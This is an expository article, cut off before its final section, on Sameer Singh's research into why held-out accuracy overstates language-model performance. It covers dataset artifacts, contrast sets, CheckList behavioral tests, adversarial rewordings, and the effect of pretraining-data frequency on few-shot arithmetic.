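# Sameer Singh on evaluating language models beyond accuracy

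## Why Singh says held-out accuracy overstates what a model can do

Sameer Singh is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Irvine, who works on the robustness and interpretability of machine-learning systems that process text. His UC Irvine faculty profile lists a 2014 doctorate from the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, and a postdoctoral position at the University of Washington. Since the late 2010s he has argued, mostly in co-written papers, that the standard score for a language model is not enough to judge whether the model works.

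### How researchers train and test a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, adjusting its numerical settings until it predicts missing or following words well. In the late 2010s, researchers usually then fine-tuned the model, training it further on thousands of solved examples of a single task, such as film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative". People who use a chatbot today write a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language that the model responds to, instead of fine-tuning the model.

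To evaluate a fine-tuned model, researchers split their examples into a training set and a test set before training starts. The model trains only on the training set, and its held-out accuracy is the share of the test set it gets right. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a leaderboard is a public ranking of scores on it. Two benchmarks from this period come up often. SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, contains questions that paid online workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. SNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model must label whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither.

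Testing on held-out examples exposes a model that has only memorized its training set, but not one that relies on patterns the training and test sets share. Singh's argument starts from those patterns.

### The claim and its premises

In the abstract of a May 2019 talk at Stanford, *Discovering Bugs in NLP Models Using Natural Perturbations*, Singh wrote that it is hard to know when a natural language processing (NLP) model is "good enough" because "held-out accuracy metrics significantly overestimate real-world performance". The abstract gives no figure for the overestimate. In July 2020, while announcing CheckList, a method for testing models on specially written inputs, he asked on Twitter whether NLP models are "as good as they seem on leaderboards" and replied that "we know they're not" (UC Irvine, *Sameer Singh Wins Best Paper Award at ACL 2020*, 2020).

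Neither statement spells out the reasoning. The joint papers supply most of it, and it comes to this:

1. Test items share accidental patterns with training items, because the same process produced both.
2. A model can score well by using those patterns in place of the ability that the test's designers wanted to measure.
3. The inputs that users type lack those patterns.
4. So the score exceeds the model's performance in use.

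### Accidental patterns in the data

In both the training and test sets of SNLI, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in a pair where the first sentence entails the second. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) point this out in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, drawing on earlier work. The word "cat" has no bearing on entailment, but a model that avoids the answer "entailment" whenever the word appears will score higher on both sets.

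Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, worked out how such patterns arise. Singh is one of the seven authors. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single word, taken alone, carries information about the right answer. With two possible labels, each word should then occur equally often with either. Now suppose that the people who write the examples have a slight bias. Whenever they think of a negative review containing "amazing", they discard it with probability *r* and think of another. All the positive reviews with "amazing" survive, and a share 1 − *r* of the negative ones does. The chance that a review with "amazing" is positive becomes

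1 / (1 + (1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*).

The value is 0.5 with no bias and 0.67 if the writers discard half of the negative cases. Collecting more data the same way does not change the value and only makes the pattern more reliable for a model to exploit.

The same reasoning leads to a statistical test. It compares how often a word occurs with a given label to the share expected by chance, adjusting for how common the word is. SNLI has three labels, so the chance share is one third. At the strict threshold the team chose, a word that occurs 100 times must appear with one label about 57% of the time to count as a deviation, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36%. A very large number of SNLI words exceeded the threshold, including ordinary ones such as "for", "to" and "there".

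The team then tested whether models learn to associate these words with labels. They gave one-word inputs to ALBERT, a small language model fine-tuned on SNLI, and compared the 50 words most strongly tied to a label with the 50 least tied to it. ALBERT gave the label a higher probability for the first group, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, a similar benchmark with about a hundredth of the data, the difference was 2.2 points for another model. The team concedes that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how a model treats a word in a sentence.

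*Competency Problems* concedes that real film reviews containing the word "amazing" tend to be positive, so a model meant to sort real reviews does well to use the word. Relying on it becomes a fault only when someone takes the score as evidence that the model understands how language expresses sentiment. Some patterns in a test set therefore do recur in what users type, and how far a score overstates performance depends on whether the model has learned those patterns or ones that don't recur.

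### Right answers that do not hang together

In *Are Red Roses Red?*, Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh (2019) tested whether models that answer a question correctly have the understanding the answer suggests. For each question a model had answered correctly, they used grammatical rules to generate another question whose answer follows from the first answer, and counted how often the model got that one right too. If a picture contains one bird, the answer to "Are there any birds?" is yes and the answer to "Are there 2 birds?" is no. One model answered that there was 1 bird, but got both of these questions wrong.

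To check that the implications were sound, the team showed crowd workers the original question and answer without the picture. The workers felt able to answer 99% of the implied questions about pictures, and 97% of those answers were correct. They attempted only 13% of unrelated control questions.

Three models that answer questions about pictures were consistent in 72.5% to 75.0% of cases on average, and four SQuAD models in 70.9% to 72.9%. The picture models did worst on questions whose correct answer was no. After correctly answering *n* to a "how many" question, they were right only 22.4% to 35.3% of the time when asked whether there were *n* + 1, although guessing would give 50%. A model with a special component for counting scored lowest. Ribeiro and his co-authors found a likely cause in the training data, where numbers appear in 12.3% of answers but only 0.3% of questions.

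Training on generated implications raised the picture models' consistency on new generated ones from under 76% to at least 94%. On implications written by people, their consistency rose only from 72–74% to 76–78%. Much of the gain seems to have come from learning the generator's rules, which is the same problem that makes held-out accuracy overstate what a model can do.

### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (26 authors, including Singh) test the same suspicion by editing test items. Experts change an item as little as possible, usually so that its correct answer changes. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on that set only if it gets every item right.

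Gardner and colleagues give the example of a negative film review. The reviewer had "quite high hopes" despite a bad review in the paper, was "extremely tolerant", sat through the whole film and felt "quite sick by the end". The editor made the review positive by changing only two words, replacing "tolerant" with "amused" and "sick" with "happy". A model that relies on the phrase "bad review" would call both versions negative. The ordinary test contains only the original, which the model gets right, so only the contrast set exposes the error. But a model that only checks for "sick" and "happy" would get both versions right. Gardner and colleagues accept in general terms that a contrast set can show that a model lacks an ability but can never confirm that it has one.

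They built contrast sets for ten benchmarks and tested a strong model of the time on each. For four of the benchmarks, some of the authors also answered items that others had edited.

| Benchmark and task | Model, original items | Model, edited items | Model, whole set right | People, original items | People, edited items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
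| Perspectrum, for or against a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref, who or what a word refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES, applying a text to a new case | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

The largest fall, from 79.9 to 54.2, came on DROP, which requires arithmetic using information in a paragraph. People's scores fell less than the models' on all four benchmarks that people tried, so harder items cannot explain the whole fall, though people still lost 6.8 points on Quoref. *Competency Problems* later criticized the edited film reviews. Every edit had flipped the label, and the edited reviews contained about as many telltale words as the originals. According to the paper, edits remove such patterns only if they flip the label about half the time.

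These experiments support the first two premises well for models from 2017 to 2020, but they provide little evidence about users, who do not type minimal edits of test items.

### New text, same ranking

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) tested more than 100 models under conditions closer to ordinary use. They repeated the procedure used to create SQuAD on new Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. They scored the models by F1, which measures how far the words of a model's answer overlap with those of a reference answer. Scores hardly changed on the new Wikipedia articles, but fell on average by 3.8 points on the newspaper articles, 14.0 on the Reddit posts and 17.4 on the Amazon reviews. The best model, XLNet, tied with human volunteers at 95.1 on SQuAD, but scored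 81.7 on the Amazon reviews, where the volunteers scored 92.1.

So far this supports Singh. His research group, UCI NLP, also lists a 2023 study with Elena Kochkina as first author that found a "dramatic drop" when rumor-checking models, often over 90% accurate, were tested on a dataset other than the one they had trained on. But Miller's team also found that the old scores closely predicted the new ones, so models near the top of the leaderboard generally stayed there. A straight line accounted for 89% of the variation between models on Amazon reviews and 97% on newspaper text, and each extra point on SQuAD went with 1.0 to 1.4 extra points on the three new sources.

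Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same pattern in image models when the dataset, region or year changed, with fits above 0.98 (where 1 is perfect) in most of the cases they highlight. The pattern did not hold for tissue slides from a hospital outside the training set, where models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that mislabeled data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the pattern, so that the model with the better test score does worse elsewhere.

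The objection challenges the premise that models earn their scores from accidental patterns. Most of the leading SQuAD models kept their lead on Amazon reviews, where they should have lost it if it came from quirks of Wikipedia prose. But Miller's team changed the source text while keeping the same instructions and interface for the question writers, so any habits in how people write such questions carried over. A stable ranking also helps a buyer choose between two models, but it doesn't show whether either is good enough, which is the question Singh raises in his 2019 abstract.

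### Old failures and current models

Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, objected to how researchers use results like these. His example in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) is a well-known 2017 attack on SQuAD models that added distracting text to the paragraphs. The best model in the original study fell from 81 to 39 on the harder version of the attack. XLNet-Base, from 2019, fell from 89 to 69, making about half as many errors on the altered paragraphs, yet papers went on citing the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. Bowman asks anyone who reports a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it.

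Contrast sets do well on the last of these checks because their authors wrote them without a model in the loop, and Bowman cites them with approval. The objection again bears on the premise about models. It is settled that a model *can* score well by relying on accidental patterns, but how much any given model does so has to be measured anew. The figures above describe ALBERT, BERT, XLNet and their contemporaries, and should not be used to describe a model in use in 2026.

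### The gap in 2026

Recent studies still find that models perform worse in use than on tests, though mostly for reasons other than the one Singh's early papers stress. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios, some with the help of a language model. Such models score almost perfectly on medical licensing exams. But in a sample of 30 conversations, participants often gave the model incomplete or wrong information, and the models sometimes misled them, according to Nature Asia (2026). The researchers conclude that existing benchmarks don't predict these problems. The models tested, including GPT-4o, date from 2024, so Bowman's caution applies here too.

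Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical benchmark questions to seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. They sent the questions once through the developers' programming interface (the API), where most benchmark scores come from, and once through the public chat page. Accuracy was 3.4 points higher through the API on average. Because the questions were the same, patterns in the data cannot explain the difference. The companies do not reveal exactly which model version serves the chat page, so the study could match models across the two routes only approximately.

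*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test of the premise about users. It compared 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents with 1,229 problems from two versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models repair or extend real software. In 88% of the real requests, the developer stated the problem and little else, compared with only 7% of the benchmark problems. The team then rewrote 381 benchmark problems to match the real requests and ran seven models on the original and rewritten versions. All seven solved fewer of the rewritten problems, by 6.4 points on average, and MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second.

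So users' inputs differ from test items, and the score overstates performance. Rewriting the problems in a casual style while keeping all their information made no significant difference, which is evidence against the idea that models rely on the benchmark's formal wording. Performance fell when content was missing. In four models that Kim and colleagues examined more closely, leaving out the description of how the software should behave lowered scores on bug repairs by 8.0 points. They did not test the strongest coding models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Opus 5. They also did not give the short requests to human programmers, so part of the drop may occur whenever a request is vague, whoever receives it.

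## Behavioral tests and adversarial inputs

A single accuracy figure does not show developers where a model goes wrong. To help them find out, Singh and three colleagues proposed CheckList as a supplement to benchmarks in *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu et al., 2020). They took the idea from software engineering, where testers often give a program chosen inputs and check its outputs without looking at its code. A behavioral test does the same with a language model, so outsiders can also use it on a commercial model whose training data and inner workings are secret.

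### How CheckList works

A tester fills in a table with abilities as rows and types of test as columns. The authors suggest ten abilities to start with: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typos and irrelevant changes, names of people and places, fairness, the order of events, negation, what a pronoun refers to, who did what to whom, and logical consistency. Testers should add whatever else their own task requires. The columns are:

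- **Minimum functionality test:** simple inputs with known correct answers.
- **Invariance test:** a change to the input that should leave the output the same.
- **Directional expectation test:** a change to the input that should push the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

Suppose an airline wants to check a model that labels messages as positive, negative or neutral. For a minimum functionality test of negation, the tester writes the template "I {negation} {verb} the {thing}" and supplies two negations ("didn't" and "can't say I"), two verbs ("love" and "like") and three things ("food", "flight" and "service"). The software generates all 12 combinations, and every sentence is negative. If the model gets the six sentences with "didn't" right but labels the six with "can't say I" positive, its failure rate is 50%. A tester who wrote a few examples by hand, all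 with "didn't", would miss the problem.

For an invariance test, the tester takes 20 real tweets to the airline and replaces one city with another, such as Chicago with Dallas. If the model's label changes for two tweets, the failure rate is 10%. Ribeiro and his co-authors count a change only if the model's probability also moves by more than 0.1, which excludes near-ties. For a directional test, the tester adds "You are lame." to the end of the same 20 tweets. The model's positive score should not rise, so if it rises by more than 0.1 for three tweets, the failure rate is 15%. Neither test needs labeled tweets, because each compares the model's output for the changed tweet with its output for the original.

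CheckList also uses a language model, RoBERTa, to suggest words for the templates. For "I really ___ the flight", RoBERTa predicts "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", and the tester sorts these into positive and negative lists.

### What the tests found

In November 2019 the team tested sentiment services sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, that the team had fine-tuned on film reviews. The table shows some of their failure rates as percentages.

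| Test, with an example | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly positive or negative words: "I despised that aircraft." | Minimum functionality | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Negated negative: "The food is not poor." | Minimum functionality | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negation at the end: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Minimum functionality | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
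| Change of opinion: "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | Minimum functionality | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| One place name for another | Invariance | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| A random link or user name added | Invariance | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| A negative phrase added | Directional | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

Behavioral tests revealed a weakness in BERT's handling of negation that its held-out score did not. About 18% of the film-review test items contain a negation, and BERT got 91.5% of those right, but it failed most of the behavioral test sentences with the negation at the end. Even a developer who had checked accuracy on the negated reviews separately would have seen no problem.

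The team found similar failures in other tasks. On Quora Question Pairs, a benchmark for deciding whether two questions ask the same thing, BERT and RoBERTa both score above human accuracy. But RoBERTa wrongly labeled pairs like "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" as different 98.6% of the time, and pairs like "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" as the same 100% of the time. A model that only compared the order of the names would make the same mistakes. In another test, a larger BERT model with an F1 score of 93.2 on SQuAD was given text saying that one person was not a doctor and another was, and had to identify the doctor. It chose the wrong person 89.1% of the time when the doctor was a woman and 3.2% of the time when the doctor was a man.

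These inputs don't look much like the models' training data. In the slides for their conference talk, Ribeiro and colleagues concede that some failures are unsurprising, since SQuAD has no paragraphs of two short sentences, but they argue that no training set will cover everything people write. That is a good reason to run the tests, but it also limits what a failure rate means. BERT's 84.8% is the share of sentences from one template that it got wrong, and it doesn't measure how often a customer would encounter the error.

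### Whether testers find more bugs with CheckList

The Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service already tested it on public benchmarks and on in-house sets for negation and emojis, and added new examples whenever customers reported bugs. In a session of about five hours, the team came up with about 30 tests and ran about 20 with the researchers' help. The tests covered cases the researchers had not considered, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and complaints phrased as wishes ("I wish it was good"). The team found many bugs it had not known about and planned to fix them. Ribeiro and colleagues do not say how many bugs the team found, and there was no comparison group. Ribeiro also worked for Microsoft, at Microsoft Research.

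A second study did have a comparison group. Eighteen people with some training in the field, eight from industry and ten from universities, had two hours to test BERT on Quora Question Pairs using only minimum functionality tests. Six worked unaided, six received the list of abilities, and six received the list plus the template software. Participants rated the severity of each failure from 1 to 5, and the last column shows how many were rated 3 ("worth investigating and fixing") or higher.

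| Group (averages per person) | Tests written | Inputs per test | Abilities covered | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 5.8 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| List of abilities | 10.2 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 13.5 | 198.0 | 7.8 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came from the list. Templates multiplied the number of inputs by about 40 but added less than one bug per person, which is too small a difference to rely on with six people in each group. A new rater reached nearly the same totals, so the result does not depend on participants overrating the bugs they found. The study is good evidence that prompting people to think about negation or word order helps them find errors they would otherwise miss.

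### Searching for errors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model makes a mistake. The idea came from image recognition, where a change too small to see can make a model label a panda as a gibbon, but any change to text is visible. The conference tutorial *Adversarial Examples in NLP* (Singh, 2019) organizes the subject around three questions.

A small change to an input can alter a character, a word or a whole sentence. Changing a character is easy to overlook but often produces nonsense. Swapping one real word for another avoids this but can change the meaning. For example, replacing "like" with "hate" in "I like this movie" reverses it. Rewording the whole sentence gives the most natural result, but it is hard to guarantee that the meaning stays the same.

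Testers can search for adversarial inputs using the model's internal calculations, its probabilities or only its final answers, depending on how much access they have. Singh notes that even unlimited access to the answers is often unrealistic.

For a model that assigns labels, misbehavior can mean any wrong label or one particular wrong label. For a translation system, a tester might check whether a certain word is missing from the output.

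Singh lists security, evaluation and bug-finding among the uses of adversarial examples. He justifies their use in evaluation with one line, "Held-out test error is not enough". He and his three co-presenters give a fuller reason in a later tutorial, *Robustness and Adversarial Examples in Natural Language Processing* (Chang, He and colleagues, 2021). They argue that a system can do well on average and still make a rare, disastrous error. In 2017, Facebook's translation system turned a man's Arabic "Good morning" into a Hebrew phrase meaning "Attack them", and Israeli police held him for several hours. An average score gives no warning of such an error. The tutorial's outline offers no evidence on whether an adversarial search would have found this one.

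### An example: rules that keep the meaning

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, built a search for rewordings that change a model's answer but not the meaning of the question. It starts from an input *x* that the model gets right. Software translates *x* into Portuguese and French and back again to produce candidate paraphrases, and gives each candidate *x′* the score

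S(*x*, *x′*) = min(1, P(*x′* | *x*) / P(*x* | *x*)),

where P(*x′* | *x*) is the probability that the round trip turns *x* into *x′*. The division is there because a sentence with many good paraphrases spreads its probability thinly among them, which would make each look worse than it is. If a candidate scores above a threshold, which the team set using crowd workers' judgments, and the model's answer changes, the search has found an adversarial example.

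The software then looks for replacements that work across many inputs, such as "color" to "colour". It discards rules that it estimates preserve the meaning less than 90% of the time, and picks a varied set that causes many errors. A person accepts or rejects each remaining rule. In a model that answers questions about pictures, changing "color" to "colour" turned 2.2% of all correct answers into wrong ones, and changing "What" to "Which" before a noun did so for 3.9%. The training data contained no questions beginning with "Which" and probably used mostly American spelling, which explains both results.

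Two experiments support having people review the adversarial inputs that software generates. In the first, crowd workers had ten attempts to reword a question about a picture so that the model failed, and other workers judged whether the meaning had stayed the same. People working alone succeeded in 34% of cases, the software alone in 36%, and people choosing from the software's five best candidates in 45%. In the second, 26 experts wrote their own rules for rewording inputs and then reviewed 20 of the software's. The experts' rules overturned 3.0% of the picture model's correct answers and 3.3% of a sentiment model's, while the software's rules that they accepted overturned 14.2% and 10.9%. Reviewing the software's rules also took less time than writing their own. For picture questions, the experts accepted on average only 8.7 of the 20 rules, because they did not think the others preserved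 the meaning.

Finally, the team applied the most widely accepted rules to the training data and retrained both models. Errors on reworded inputs fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for the picture model and from 12.6% to 3.4% for the sentiment model, with no significant change in accuracy on ordinary inputs. But the same rules produced both the reworded inputs and the new training data, so the result does not show that either model makes fewer errors on reworded inputs in general.

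### Two ways to find a bug

A behavioral test checks an ability that someone chose in advance, while an adversarial search finds the model's errors first and a person then works out what they have in common. The 2018 team therefore didn't need to suspect that British spelling would cause errors before the search found it. A search can also supply new behavioral tests, because once it has found a rule like changing "color" to "colour", anyone can run that rule as an invariance test on other models.

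It is less certain how much an automated search adds to careful hand-testing. *STELLAR* (2026) describes a search that found nine types of failure in NaviQA-II, an industrial assistant. An expert with seven years' experience of testing such systems said that earlier tests had often caught six of them, had caught a seventh in a different form, and had missed the other two.

### Should both be standard?

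In their talk, Ribeiro and colleagues call for a shared suite of tests for each language task, to serve alongside accuracy as a second common evaluation. Someone would have to decide which tests to include. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and George Dahl of Google (2021) argue that experts who write test items lean toward phenomena that researchers already study. They accept such items for diagnosing particular faults but not as a broad benchmark that sets the field's priorities. CheckList's user study supports this claim, since people who received a list of abilities mostly found bugs in those abilities. Failure rates also depend on which sentences the tester includes, as the CheckList team acknowledges, so an average over a whole suite would mean very little.

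Bowman and Dahl are more critical of benchmarks made of items that a chosen model gets wrong. Suppose models A and B each fail 100 of 1,000 questions, and 20 of those failures are the same. On a test built from A's 100 failures, A scores 0% and B scores 80%, though the two are equally accurate on the full set. A model can therefore gain an advantage on such a test by being different from A. The test also leaves out every skill A has mastered, so a later model could lose one of those skills without anyone noticing. They argue that benchmarks need better items, reliable labels, enough questions to detect small differences and some penalty for social bias, and that adversarial collection provides none of these.

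The argument is convincing against using adversarial sets to rank models, but weaker against the two methods described here. The CheckList team wrote its templates by ability and ran the same ones on every model, and the 2018 rules were used to debug the models they came from. Bowman and Dahl cite CheckList as evidence that high-scoring models fail simple cases, and they see a place for contrast sets and occasional adversarial competitions alongside ordinary benchmarks.

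As with contrast sets, passing these tests proves little. The commercial services all labeled sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but the CheckList team said this shows only that they were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". Adding ever harder inputs does not help either. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024) gives the example of a model that seems to follow the rule "contains the word 'lizard'". The model could instead be following the rule "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", and a test would reveal this only if it happened to include the made-up word.

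A failed test also doesn't show that a model lacks the ability being tested, only that it gives wrong answers, which is what a user cares about. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of models that often answer questions containing negation incorrectly. They found components that handle negation correctly and components in later layers that override them with simple shortcuts. Accuracy improved greatly when they disabled the shortcuts.

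Developers can also train a model to pass the tests. The 2018 retraining did this openly, and the models trained on implied questions seem to have learned similarly, by picking up the generator's rules. CheckList's tests are public, so any developer could do the same with its templates. Fixing a known bug is still worthwhile, but afterward the old test can only show whether the bug has come back. Finding out whether the ability has improved requires new tests, preferably written by someone who has not seen the old ones.

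All this supports using both methods routinely during development, with people checking what a search finds, but not using either method to produce a single score for comparing models.

### Tests of newer models

Recent work of this kind is mostly called metamorphic testing, after the software-engineering practice from which CheckList took its invariance and directional tests. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 such tests from earlier papers and ran 36 of them about 560,000 times on Llama 3, Hermes 2 and a late-2023 version of GPT-4. The models failed 18% of the runs on average. In one case, GPT-4 changed its answer from "neutral" to "entailment" when the researchers paraphrased a sentence. But when the team checked 937 failures by hand, only about 60% were real faults. In many of the rest, the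 automatic change had altered the meaning or the expected answer was wrong, the same weakness the experts exposed in 2018. If that sample is typical, the true failure rate is nearer 11%.

de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, gave seven open-weight models 19 science and mathematics problems, each in eight versions. The steadiest, Qwen3-30B, kept nearly the same score in 79.6% of cases, and Hermes-4-70B in only 50.7%. Yet Hermes-4-70B had the higher average score, 0.67 against 0.51, so a model can be consistent and still give worse answers. Both figures need caution, because the team scored answers by how closely their text resembled a reference solution and did not check whether the final result was right. One of the eight versions also added misleading comparisons, which the team included as a stress test.

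Language models still have difficulty with negation. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), an audit by Elkins and Chun found that open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the question contained a simple negation and 100% of the time when the negation was compound. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) cites similar failures in models that match pictures to text.

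Many current models act as agents, calling other software to carry out a task and then reporting back. Their wording varies so much that an invariance test on the text is useless. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), fewer than 5% of final replies matched word for word across repeated runs, even when the agent had called the same tools in the same order. The choice of tools was more informative. Agents completed 90.2% of tasks correctly where they chose tools consistently across runs, compared with 61.2% where they did not.

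*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) tests a voice-style assistant that runs on GPT-5 and controls functions in a car. The search found that the assistant sometimes skipped part of a request, confused switching a device on with switching it off, asked needless questions or changed settings nobody had mentioned. It also confirmed changes it had not made. An expert from BMW judged all of these failures realistic. A test that read only the assistant's reply would count a false confirmation as a success, so testers also have to check the car's state.

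## After GPT-3: how training text affects test scores

Singh's early work examined models that researchers had fine-tuned for one task, on a training set anyone could read. In 2020, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion adjustable settings. GPT-3 can attempt a task without further training when given a few-shot prompt, an instruction with a few solved examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports tests of the same model on translation, reading comprehension, arithmetic and unscrambling words. OpenAI did not release the pretraining data, which came largely from the web, so outsiders could not check whether a test question was new to the model.

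OpenAI tried to remove text that overlapped with the benchmarks before training GPT-3, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Instead the team flagged every test item that shared a run of 13 words with the training data and scored GPT-3 on the remaining items. This flagged more than half of the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, yet most scores barely changed. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, the score on the unflagged items was 3 points lower. The team flagged over 90% of the items in SQuAD 2 and two other reading benchmarks. In every case it inspected, the training data contained the source paragraph but not the question and answer.

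GPT-3 also got 80.2% of three-digit additions right. The team searched the training data for the 2,000 test additions, written with a plus sign or the word "plus", and found only 17. Some wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggested to the team that GPT-3 was computing answers rather than repeating memorized ones.

Singh reviewed 2020's research in a January 2021 interview for The TWIML AI Podcast, *AI Rewind 2020*. The show notes list four topics: massive language models, their fundamental problems, their practical vulnerabilities, and evaluation. The reading list includes the GPT-3 paper, CheckList and contrast sets. A year later, he and three colleagues examined whether a model does better on numbers that are common in its training text, which OpenAI's search for whole sums could not detect.

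### Counting numbers in the training text

For *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues needed models whose pretraining data they could search. They chose GPT-J-6B, GPT-Neo-2.7B and GPT-Neo-1.3B, which the research group EleutherAI had trained on the Pile, a public collection of 800 gigabytes of English text from 22 sources. They counted how often each whole number of up to six digits appeared in the Pile, and how often two or three terms appeared within five words of each other.

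They then tested the models on 11 tasks. Two were plain multiplication and addition, with a first number below 100 and a second from 1 to 50. Two more replaced the operation with the symbol "#", so the model had to work out from the solved examples whether to multiply or add. The other seven converted units of time, such as hours into minutes.

Take the question "What is 23 times 18?", whose answer is 414. The team counted how often 23 appears in the Pile, how often it appears near 18, and how often it appears near 414. They asked GPT-J to multiply 23 by the numbers from 1 to 50, repeated this with five random choices of solved examples, and averaged the accuracy. They did the same for 24, a more common number, and GPT-J's accuracy was more than 20 points higher. After doing this for all 100 first numbers, they ranked the numbers by count and calculated the performance gap:

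Δ = accuracy on the most common 10% − accuracy on the least common 10%.

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right. Its accuracy was 77.6 points higher on the ten most common numbers than on the ten least common, so it must have been at least 77.6% on the most common and at most 22.4% on the least common. Even the less common numbers appear in the Pile millions of times.

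The table shows GPT-J's results. The last column ranks questions by how often the first number appears near the correct answer.

| Task | Solved examples | Accuracy (%) | Gap by first number (points) | Gap by first number and answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 | 89.9 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9 | 73.3 | 82.6 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| Addition | 16 | 88.6 | 16.4 | 31.0 |
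| Multiplication as "#" | 2 | 3.1 | 14.1 | 14.2 |
| Multiplication as "#" | 16 | 11.0 | 39.6 | 42.6 |
| Addition as "#" | 2 | 7.8 | 18.1 | 28.3 |
| Addition as "#" | 16 | 26.2 | 38.5 | 49.9 |

Given 16 examples, GPT-J converted hours into minutes with 42.8% accuracy, with a gap of 80.1 points between the numbers that appear most often near the unit in the training text and those that appear least often. It reached 100% with no gap when converting decades into years, which only requires adding a zero.

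The gap usually widened as the team added solved examples, which Razeghi and colleagues take as a further sign that the model relies on patterns in its training text. But the gap also depends on overall accuracy. A model that gets 3.1% of all questions right cannot average more than 31% on any tenth of them, so its gap cannot exceed 31 percentage points. As accuracy rises from a low level, the gap will widen for any model that learns the easier questions first. The same limit may explain why the two smaller models, which were less accurate, had smaller gaps.

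### What the authors claim

Razeghi and Singh discussed the study on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in April 2022. In *Machine Learning 'Street Talk' Podcast Features Reality Check from Sameer Singh*, UC Irvine's Shani Murray quotes co-host Keith Duggar telling them that the paper "proves it's not doing reasoning". The description of the episode, *Yasaman Razeghi & Prof. Sameer Singh* (2022), similarly states that language models do well on reasoning tasks only "because they memorise the dataset".

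The paper contains neither claim. Razeghi and colleagues write, "We are not making a causal claim here", and warn that they may not have ruled out other explanations. They claim that accuracy correlates strongly with frequency in these models, and that nobody can interpret a few-shot score properly without information about the pretraining data. They add that a gap of zero would not prove that a model reasons, but may be necessary before anyone can say that it does. Razeghi told Murray that the results raise "serious concerns about the robustness of their reasoning capabilities", which is also a much weaker claim than Duggar's.

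The paper's wording is sometimes less careful. The team often calls the correlation an "effect" and writes that it "should not happen if the model is performing reasoning". The version published that December has a narrower title, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning* (2022).

Requiring a gap of zero seems too strict. Someone who knows how to multiply will still make more mistakes with 23 than with 20, and that doesn't mean they are reciting memorized answers. But occasional slips cannot explain a gap of 77.6 points. Whatever causes the gap, a model that fails at least three-quarters of the time on the less common two-digit numbers has no dependable method for two-digit multiplication.

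### Is frequency the cause?

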